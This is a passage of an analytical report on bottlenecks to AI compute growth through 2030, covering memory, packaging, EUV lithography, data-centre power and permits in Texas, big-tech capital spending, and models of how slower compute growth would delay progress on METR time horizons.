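These quarterly shares are better evidence of scarcity than the annual ones. Almost nobody else buys CoWoS packaging, so AI designers would account for most of its use even in a glut. A fall from 99% to 84% of capacity suggests that some capacity stood idle or went to smaller customers. Estimates for single quarters are uncertain, however, because they depend on when Epoch assumes designers used the parts.

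Packaging became less scarce because TSMC could expand it quickly. According to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, and will reach about 100,000 at the end of 2026. Average capacity in 2026 would then be about 1.6x that of 2025. If each unit of chip area also gets 1.35x faster, as Dean assumes, packaging would allow the computing power of new chips to grow about 2.1x, which is less than the recent 2.5x. Packaging could therefore become a bottleneck again if memory makers catch up.

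The world spent about $18 billion on HBM in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and demand from the four designers grew even faster. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Much of the increase came from designers putting more memory in each chip, so the cost share alone does not prove a shortage. Stronger evidence is that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the lithography machines in them.

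### Why memory makers build slowly

Memory makers entered the AI boom with too few chip factories (fabs). According to Patel, they had built none for three or four years because prices were low and they were losing money in 2023. He thinks they could have seen the demand coming in 2024, when AI models began to reason at length and so had to keep much more text in memory. Memory prices took about a year to reflect the demand, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. A memory fab takes two years to build, so Patel expects little new space before late 2027 or 2028. Until then the makers have almost nowhere to put new machines, so Micron has bought an older chip factory in Taiwan for the space.

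Memory makers can also convert existing DRAM lines to HBM, but each gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which leaves less memory for the rest of the market. The HBM in one B300 uses as much wafer capacity as the memory in 70 to 100 phones with 12 GB each.

Patel expects high prices to shift memory from consumer devices to AI chips. The memory in an iPhone has risen in cost from about $50 to $150, and makers of cheaper phones, whose margins are thinner, are cutting production. He projects that world smartphone sales will fall from 1.1 billion to about 800 million in 2026 and to 500–600 million in 2027. Consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand, so there is memory to divert, though AI chips gain less of it than consumer devices give up.

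His interviewer asked whether AI chips could use ordinary DRAM and avoid the loss. Patel answered that a processor has limited room along its edges for connections, and that bandwidth matters more than capacity. A stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of edge delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Slower chips might still suit AI agents that work unattended for hours, but Patel doubts that customers with valuable tasks would accept the wait.

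Memory makers now have plenty of money to expand capacity. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. The company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in all of 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025. The 2026 spending is about half of the third-quarter profit. SK Hynix also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that comes from a one-off investment gain.

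Such caution makes sense after the 2023 downturn in the memory market. The owner of a fab that opens in 2028 has to sell its memory for many years afterwards, and can't know whether AI companies will still be buying. Long contracts move some of this risk to the customers. SK Hynix has agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, according to *Samsung* (Chen, 2026).

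### When the shortage might end

Forecasts of when the shortage will end have moved later. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM to stay scarce through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's report on its conference call. By July 2026, it was predicting that the wider memory shortage would peak in 2027 and last through 2030 (TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026)), and it repeated the 2030 date in October. Samsung said in July that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would continue through 2028. At the end of October, both companies still expected it to last for years (Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (2026)).

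These companies profit when customers believe them, because a buyer who expects years of scarcity will sign a long contract at a high price. TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* makes a similar point about their need to reassure investors. Investors seem unconvinced, since even after a sharp rise in October, SK Hynix's shares were down by half from their mid-year peak. An earlier article by Wang, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026), describes investors' fear that data centre spending will end in oversupply.

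Samsung's date fits the construction schedule better than SK Hynix's. If fabs begun in 2026 open in late 2027 and 2028, supply should improve noticeably from 2028. The shortage would last through 2030 only if demand outgrew that new supply too. However, one $13 billion SK Hynix plant won't start until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

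A compute forecast doesn't depend heavily on when the shortage ends. A shortage means only that customers want more than they can get at the current price, and supply can still grow quickly. The HBM market nearly doubled in 2025, when memory was already the main bottleneck. A glut in 2028 would be stronger evidence against fast growth than a continued shortage, because it would probably mean that AI companies had cut their orders.

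### The lithography ceiling

The hardest machines to get for new fabs are the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on both logic and memory wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Patel expects them to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029, and in the March interview he worked out how many AI chips they allow.

He starts with a gigawatt of Rubin chips, which takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so those wafers alone need 1.1 million exposures. Memory and the 5 nm wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine exposes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

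75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel uses 3.5 machines per gigawatt. He puts the number already installed at 250 to 300 and ASML's production at about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by the end of the decade. That adds up to about 700 machines by the end of 2030. If they made nothing but AI chips, they could supply

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW a year

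The table applies his figures to each year, assuming 275 machines at the start and a steady rise in ASML's production after 2027. The last column continues the recent trend, in which the power of new chips doubles every year.

| Year | EUV machines at year end | All used for AI | Half used for AI | Needed to stay on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 345 | 99 GW | 49 GW | 28 GW |
| 2027 | 425 | 121 GW | 61 GW | 56 GW |
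| 2028 | 512 | 146 GW | 73 GW | 110 GW |
| 2029 | 605 | 173 GW | 86 GW | 220 GW |
| 2030 | 705 | 201 GW | 101 GW | 440 GW |

If new compute keeps growing 2.5x a year, making the AI chips would take half of all EUV capacity in about 2027 and all of it in 2029. By 2030 it would take more than twice as many EUV machines as Patel expects to exist. This growth therefore can't last until 2030 unless the calculation is badly wrong.

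Slower forecasts fit under the ceiling. On Dean's path after 2027, chipmakers add about 290 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is about 100 GW under the same assumptions about energy efficiency, or half of the ceiling. Europe 2031 forecasts 370 GW in total by 2031, with growth slowing to 1.25x a year, which implies about 74 GW of new chips in the final year. Sam Altman's stated goal of 52 GW a year for OpenAI, which Patel considers reasonable, would take a quarter of the ceiling. OpenAI's rivals want similar amounts, but they can't all get them if phones, PCs and other customers keep half of the machines.

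Patel's estimate of the ceiling is too high in one respect, because he applied one speed to every machine although the oldest are slower than new ones. It is too low in another, because he left out future improvements, such as the light sources with twice the power that ASML is developing. Memory makers also hope to build DRAM in many vertical layers towards 2030, which would yield far more bits per exposure but require refitting their fabs. Doubling the output of every machine would bring the 2030 ceiling close to the 440 GW that the trend requires, but only if AI used all of that output.

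Another way around the ceiling would be to make AI chips on the older 7 nm process, which doesn't need EUV machines. Patel's interviewer noted that Nvidia's much newer B100 is only about three times faster than the 7 nm A100 at 16-bit arithmetic. Patel replied that peak speed understates the gap, because a large model runs on many chips and loses time whenever data moves between them. He said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform about 20 times better than the earlier Hopper generation on two large Chinese models at 100 tokens per second.

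But Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of TSMC's process, as Patel himself says. Nearly all of that gain must have come from better design and networking, and designers could carry some of it over to a 7 nm chip. Patel agrees that some improvements would carry over, and thinks the industry might turn to older fabs if compute became valuable enough. Chips made there would use more electricity for the same work, so they would ease the shortage of chips but worsen the shortage of electricity.

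### Can ASML build more machines?

ASML has raised its production plans since Patel spoke. In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, would add 30% for 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, passing 100 a year about two years earlier than Patel expected. ASML may add about a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

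Even so, the 2030 ceiling hardly changes, because most of the machines running then will have been built before the expansion.

| ASML's production after 2027 | Machines at end of 2030 | Ceiling in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | about 700 | 200 GW |
| 110 a year | about 755 | 216 GW |
| 122 a year | about 790 | 226 GW |
| 30% more every year | about 865 | 247 GW |

In April ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised to use all possible means to avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck. But in October he said that planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030. ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September, but the first part won't open until 2029.

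Patel thinks ASML would struggle to expand faster even if it wanted to, because a few highly specialised suppliers, such as the optics maker Zeiss, can't train new staff quickly. Fouquet disagrees and says ASML's suppliers are not holding it back. If he is right, the pace of ASML's expansion depends more on how much demand it expects. The company now asks for down payments large enough to hurt customers who cancel, which should make customers' forecasts more credible.

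The AI industry can afford more lithography machines. Patel puts the cost of 3.5 machines at $1.2 billion and the cost of a gigawatt data centre with its chips at about $50 billion. Paying several times the normal price for lithography would add little to an AI company's total costs, and could be worthwhile if ASML could use the money to make machines sooner.

Some evidence also points against an EUV shortage in the next few years. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it didn't expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion. But TSMC may have reserved its machines early, in which case the shortage will fall on other buyers. It may also be planning for slower growth than AI companies want. Patel reports that suppliers throughout the industry keep telling SemiAnalysis its forecasts are too high.

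### Export controls and Taiwan

Export controls have mainly changed who gets the chips. Before the US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled as much as they could. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month, worth about $1.4 billion. In the next quarter, the share of HBM going to buyers other than the four US designers fell from 36% to 15%, and the US companies soon bought nearly all of it. The controls therefore helped US developers keep growing and slowed Chinese ones.

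Export controls also left some finished chips unused. When the US restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in April 2025, Nvidia was left with 600,000 to 700,000 of them, Epoch AI estimates. At the end of the year, it reportedly held 700,000 H200s, which it probably meant to sell to Chinese customers. An H200 does about as much computing as an H100, so the H200 stock equalled roughly 3–4% of all the AI compute sold by then. Nvidia could still sell the chips, so the controls mostly delayed their use.

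ASML doesn't sell its EUV machines in China, and China can't yet replace them. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030 but not to make them in large numbers. He does expect it to make its own machines for older processes by then, perhaps 100 a year, while ASML makes hundreds. Nvidia, in turn, depends on China for many of its circuit boards.

Memory and lithography limits slow the growth of chip output, but a war over Taiwan could wipe out most current output. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic and packages nearly all leading AI chips. Patel estimates that if TSMC's Taiwanese fabs were destroyed, Intel and Samsung could supply only 10 to 20 GW of AI chips a year, compared with the hundreds of GW he otherwise thinks possible by 2030. Evacuating TSMC's engineers wouldn't restore production quickly, because new leading-edge fabs take years to build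 and chipmaking machines contain Taiwanese chips.

On the trend above, the world's data centres will hold a little over 110 GW of AI chips at the end of 2027. If Taiwan's output stopped then, new chips would add only 10–20% to that total over the following year, instead of doubling it as the trend predicts. A growing share of those new chips would replace worn-out ones. Losing data centres would do far less lasting damage. If a fifth of the world's AI data centres went offline while chip production stayed on trend, factories would replace the lost chips in about three months.

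## Can the data centres be powered, permitted and financed?

AI chips need a data centre and a power supply before they can be used. The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824 MW, which is roughly what the city of San Diego uses on average. Cooling and other equipment add about a fifth at a site like New Carlisle, bringing the total to about 1,200 MW. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and chip counts, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

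Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The sites now under construction won't keep up that pace. The biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Even if chips become 26% more energy-efficient every year, the largest site's computing capacity would then double only about every eleven months. The *International AI Safety Report* projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, so companies will have to start much larger sites soon or link several together.

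Forecasts of total demand differ widely. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) cites a projection of 100 GW for AI worldwide in 2030. The industry would pass that level before the end of 2027 if the power of new chips kept doubling every year. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), forecasts that the US alone will add 21 GW of data centres of all kinds in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If additions grow by the same percentage each year in between, they will total about 236 GW over the five years, more than two and a half times the record demand on the Texas grid.

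### Why the grid is slow

Grid operators have to meet peak demand with a reserve, so they count power plants by *firm capacity*, the amount they can rely on when supply is tightest. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US to add about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising to a little over 20 GW by 2030. Even if data centres took all the new capacity, they would be about 6 GW short in 2026 and over 60 GW short in 2030. PJM, the largest US grid, serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. Its capacity auction for 2027–28 already fell about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target.

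Solar plants and batteries will each add more than 20 GW of rated capacity a year, but little of that is firm, meaning available whenever it is needed. Solar panels all produce at about the same hours, so adding more doesn't help meet a peak after sunset. Four-hour batteries can cover a four-hour shortage, but once a region has enough of them, the remaining risk is longer shortages. Gas plants would help more, but developers will complete less than 10 GW of them a year in 2026 and 2027. Gas turbines and the large electrical transformers that go with them now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months, so a new gas plant takes at least four years instead of two.

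Works in Progress argues that the US has enough electricity and that the problem is delivering it. Before a grid operator connects a large customer or power plant, it simulates the grid at peak demand, works out which lines and transformers would overload, and estimates what the upgrades will cost. If the applicant then decides to go ahead, the utility starts building. When an applicant drops out, the operator may have to redo its studies of projects further back in the queue. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

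The two accounts can both be true. Texas left 42% of its generating capacity unused for half of 2024, so electricity is plentiful most of the time. But the US is short of firm capacity for a few hours a year, and of the power lines to carry it.

Data centre developers have trouble planning around grid delays. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers or circuit breakers are late, often without paying a penalty. Oracle's Larry Ellison had talked of as many as 20 buildings at Abilene, but the grid could supply only eight without new transmission lines, according to The Information. An OpenAI manager said they had almost considered assembling their own transformers.

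### Ways round the grid

The most popular solution is to generate power on site. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028. Developers can use fuel cells and piston engines from other manufacturers instead of waiting for the large turbines that utilities order. SemiAnalysis reports that this has proved far easier than many people feared.

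On-site power used to be too expensive mainly because of reliability. The grid shares its spare plants among millions of customers, while a site that generates its own power has to buy its own spares. Data centres traditionally aimed to have power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. A grid connection alone provides roughly 99.9% to 99.99%, and backup generators and batteries make up the difference. Many of Meta's AI data centres now aim for 99%, or about 88 hours of failure a year, and have no backup generators. AI companies can accept this because electricity is a small part of their costs, and a two-year delay loses them far more revenue than the extra failures.

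A data centre can also use the grid only when there is spare capacity. The asset manager Redwheel, in *Prospects for US natural gas power* (2025), considers renewables, batteries and existing gas plants the fastest and cheapest way to supply large customers, particularly those with flexible demand. A flexible site slows its work or switches to batteries during peak hours. Even if it shut down completely for 100 hours a year, it would lose only about 1% of its output, which is small compared with the benefit of connecting even a few months earlier. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* reports growing interest in this approach. SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects on-site generation to matter more, because it lets the buyer control the schedule.

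### Do chips or power run out first?

Works in Progress calls electricity the primary bottleneck and quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that every future data centre will be "power-limited". Nvidia sells chips, so Huang has some incentive to place the bottleneck elsewhere. McKinsey's *Powering AI* also forecasts a power shortfall in the short term. There is a little direct evidence too. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, or 3%, because other firms were late in delivering capacity, though the announcement doesn't specify whether they lacked power, buildings or chips.

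Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis said in spring 2026 that there were too few chips to fill the data centres then under construction, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. Epoch AI's researchers had argued in a December 2025 newsletter, listed under *AI energy use*, that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

The 30% rise in the rental price of H100s, sometimes cited as evidence for a chip shortage, could reflect a shortage of either chips or power, because an installed H100 comes with both a chip and a power connection. Inventories are more informative, because chips pile up in warehouses if power is the limit, while buildings with power stand partly empty if chips are the limit. Chiam's observation is evidence that chips are the limit.

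A rough comparison of supply forecasts also suggests that chips will be the tighter limit by 2030. On the recent trend, new AI chips will need about 28 GW worldwide in 2026. If two-thirds of them go to the US, they will need 19 GW there, close to the 21 GW of new data centres that SemiAnalysis expects. With so small a gap, a few late electrical transformers could make data centres the bottleneck, or a bad quarter for memory production could make chips the bottleneck. For 2030, SemiAnalysis expects 84 GW of new US data centres. If half of the world's most advanced lithography machines make AI chips, two-thirds of the output would need only about 67 GW. The true gap is smaller because the 84 GW includes data centres that don't run AI. It also depends on developers installing on-site power at the expected rate, which requires permits.

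### The Texas pauses

Texas has been the obvious place to build because developers can get permits for on-site gas more easily there, and several are planning campuses of 5 GW or more. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to the main Texas grid (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs that grid, responded the same day by postponing Batch Zero, its first joint study of large new customers. It also stopped giving data centres and crypto mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on.

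Abbott ordered a second pause on 21 September, telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT had finished the audit. Those permits include the air permits that on-site gas plants need, so the two orders together blocked both grid power and the main alternative to it. The second order may not have stopped every approval. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, cites a report by two campaign groups that the agency sent out preliminary approvals for three gas projects within days. Abbott's office denied that the agency had approved any permits.

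National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* shows that only the permit pause had ended, although some news stories in November claimed that the whole freeze was over. The environmental agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and its first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. There was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT was due to report on the audit by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss the results a week later.

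Texas politics have since become less favourable to developers. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers agree on stricter rules, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. She takes office on 19 January. Developers have done little to win public support. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers to the audit, and by 3 December only six had indicated that they were willing.

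The grid pause seems not to have affected sites that were nearly finished. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of Abilene's eight buildings started running around 1 November, during the pause. Oracle had confirmed only six, with about 618 MW, so the 824 MW figure for Abilene includes two buildings whose status is uncertain.

### Opposition elsewhere

In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a ban on new data centres above 20 MW until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. Hindustan Times counted more than ten other states with similar proposals. Virginia's Loudoun County voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline shown beside the DCD article *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

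By one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data centre projects in 2025. That is about 3 GW at Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, which includes chips, or rather more if the project values exclude them. This is significant but not enough to change the national trend. Not all of this capacity was lost, since some projects were only delayed and a developer blocked in one county can build in another.

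A ban in a state like Texas would be more serious. It could cover many of the largest planned sites at once, and developers who moved elsewhere would join the back of another queue.

### Requests for power and real projects

Texas also shows why grid queues are unreliable forecasts of construction. ERCOT had requests for 143.5 GW of data centres in October 2025. By August 2026 its queue had grown to more than 1,800 projects totalling 474 GW, about 90% of them data centres. The grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that much of this load would never arrive.

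The queue grows like this because applying for a connection costs a developer much less than waiting for one. A developer who wants to build one 500 MW data centre, and doesn't know which site will get power first, can apply at four sites, adding 2 GW to the queue. Other developers apply before they have a customer, hoping to sell their place or find a tenant. As the queue lengthens, everybody has more reason to apply early. Works in Progress reports that applicants have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made to US grids since 2000. Britain has the same problem. Requests there rose from 41 GW to 125 GW in less than a year, with data centres responsible for at least 80 GW, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*.

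Texas law now requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, disclose duplicate requests and accept disconnection in an emergency. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, the results were:

| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally in the top group | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| In the second group, for further study | 158 | 127.9 GW |
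| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

These add up to slightly more than the 474 GW reported in August. Only about 13% of the capacity is in the top group, but even that would raise the state's record demand by almost three-quarters if developers built all of it and ran it at full power during the peak.

### Who pays for it

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent $224 billion on long-lived assets in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates from their latest results that they spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Free cash flow, shown in the last column, is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure.

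| Company | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | negative |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | negative |
| **Total** | **$210 billion** | **$720–740 billion** | |

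Microsoft's quarterly figures come from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. The total somewhat overstates AI spending, since over a third of Amazon's spending went to businesses outside its cloud division.

The companies have given no totals for 2027, but Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending will probably reach $1 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for the largest cloud companies. Spending would then grow by roughly 37% to 59%, after growing 77% in 2026. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, the companies would add 1.8 to 2.1 times as much compute in 2027 as in 2026, compared with the recent 2.5 times. So even very optimistic spending estimates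 imply that growth in added compute will slow somewhat in 2027.

So far the four companies have paid for their investment mostly out of their own earnings. In the twelve months to September they had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 includes a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. The companies would then have to raise about 14% of the money for their investment from outside their operations, mainly by borrowing.

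The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Some of them also have obligations that are not included in the bond total or in capital expenditure. Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun. Meta owns only 20% of two data centre projects expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent for them from 2028 and 2029.

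Reported profits don't yet reflect most of this spending. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so buying $60 billion of servers uses $60 billion of cash upfront but lowers profit by $10 billion a year. If AI revenue disappoints, the company will still be deducting the remaining cost from its profits years later.

Smaller companies that rent out AI chips have much less room for error. CoreWeave planned to invest $37–39 billion in 2026. In the third quarter it paid $846 million in interest and made a net loss of $709 million, according to Fakti.bg, which misprints the loss as billions. Without the interest it would have made a small profit before tax. Its chief executive has said there are limits to what it will pay to expand. At IREN, a similar company, net debt rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion, and its shares fell 42% in a month.

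Investors have become more nervous about the largest technology companies too. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day at the end of October. The five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a change of plans at a few firms would affect most of the growth in compute.

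### Several suppliers, the same customers

Sam Altman also warned, at a Semafor event on 16 November, that chipmakers were overestimating what OpenAI would buy because each of them assumed it would take all of their chips. According to 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, he explained that AI chips long had essentially one supplier, which could ask companies like OpenAI what they needed and plan production accordingly. Now several suppliers ask the same few customers. If OpenAI wants 10 GW of chips and three suppliers each expect to sell it 6 GW, they will plan 18 GW of production between them.

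This is more believable coming from a buyer than from a rival chipmaker. Buyers normally gain when suppliers build too much, because prices fall, and Altman had urged TSMC to "just build more capacity". He may also have been preparing people for smaller orders from OpenAI. In The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*, he still described computing as "very supply constrained". Both statements can be true, since chips can be scarce today while suppliers plan too many for 2028.

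Nvidia's shares had fallen about 29% in the month before *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reported Altman's remarks, so investors were already worried. Nvidia has also invested in some of its customers. One estimate cited by Fakti.bg is that young AI companies it has backed could provide about a quarter of its revenue next year. If investors lost confidence, those companies could lose their funding and Nvidia could lose their orders at the same time.

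The double counting does not seem to have caused much overbuilding at the factories yet. Hindustan Times found that about 50 large makers of chips, chipmaking tools and other hardware had raised their investment by half since 2024, while the five largest cloud companies had tripled theirs. TSMC's investment has fallen from about half of its sales in 2022 to a third. Its caution frustrates customers like Altman, but limits the damage if their forecasts are wrong.

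### When money runs short instead of chips

A fall in investment would come with less warning than a shortage of parts or power. Any factory or gas plant that will open in 2028 is already under construction or on order, but companies revise their spending plans every three months. They can't stop everything at once, since they have signed long contracts and a half-finished data centre earns nothing, but they can cancel projects they haven't started. A loss of confidence in early 2027 would therefore affect 2028 much more than 2027.

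Chip rental prices would help to distinguish a physical shortage from a financial slump. They rise in a shortage because customers compete for the existing chips, and fall in a slump, when anyone who still has money can rent compute cheaply.

The chips already installed would also keep running. One H100-equivalent needs about 1.1 kilowatts, or 9,600 kilowatt-hours a year. Even at the average US household price of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $1,500. AI companies were recently earning around $10,000 a year from each H100-equivalent. Before staff and repair costs, revenue could fall by 80% and owners would still be better off running their chips than switching them off. If a company like CoreWeave failed, its creditors would have good reason to sell the chips to someone who would use them.

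The world's stock of compute would keep growing even if spending on chips halved. If Epoch AI's trend holds, chipmakers will sell about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the total to 52 million. If spending then halved in 2027 and each dollar bought 30% more computing, buyers would still add about 21 million. The stock would grow by 40% instead of more than doubling.

Recovery could take longer than the slump. Suppliers that lose orders stop building factories, as memory makers did after prices collapsed in 2023, and a new factory takes two years or more to build. If investors returned in 2030 after two bad years, the supply of chips would fall short of demand until about 2032.

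## How much would slower compute growth delay AI progress?

A company that gets its chips two years late won't necessarily take two years longer to reach the next level of AI, because it can improve its software while it waits, although that research also requires chips. Models of this trade-off give delays from a few months to more than a decade. The models differ mainly in whether progress depends on how much compute a company has or how fast its compute is growing.

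Growth compounds, so halving the growth rate of compute that quadruples every year leaves it doubling every year, since two doublings make one quadrupling.

### Time horizons in proportion to compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived that METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute. So if the growth rate of compute halves, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

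They start from two assumptions. The horizon H depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by software efficiency A. Software efficiency improves at a rate that depends on experiment compute E:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^b

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much faster research goes with more experiments, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

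Software can keep improving at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^b. If software gets ahead, the next improvements are too hard for the available compute, and progress slows until the two match again. So in the long run, A grows at λ/b times the rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues find that this adjustment takes only months while compute is growing quickly.

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the two assumptions, this is possible only if a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ. If training and experiment compute also grow at the same rate, then

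growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth rate of compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if the software stays the same. They also estimate that software efficiency improves about 3.5x a year, roughly as fast as compute has grown, which puts λ/b at about 1. The horizon should then grow at about 0.9 times the rate of compute, and the two rates have in fact been nearly the same for OpenAI's models. The software estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x a year.

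### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in software. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models that each come in several sizes trained with the same methods. They inferred most of the models' time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

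If γ is constant, a log-log plot of horizon against training compute should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. One shared slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Some of the remaining error may have arisen because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size varied. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

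The test covers only the link from effective compute to time horizons. It can't show that software progress depends on experiment compute, which accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown. The historical record can't establish this either, because compute, research staff and time horizons all grew steadily over the same years, so any of several causes could explain the trends.

The lines also flatten slightly for the largest models. A curve that allows for this fits a little better, with an R² of 0.972. When Whitfill and colleagues used it in their forecast, slower compute growth delayed week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

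### Why harder milestones are delayed more

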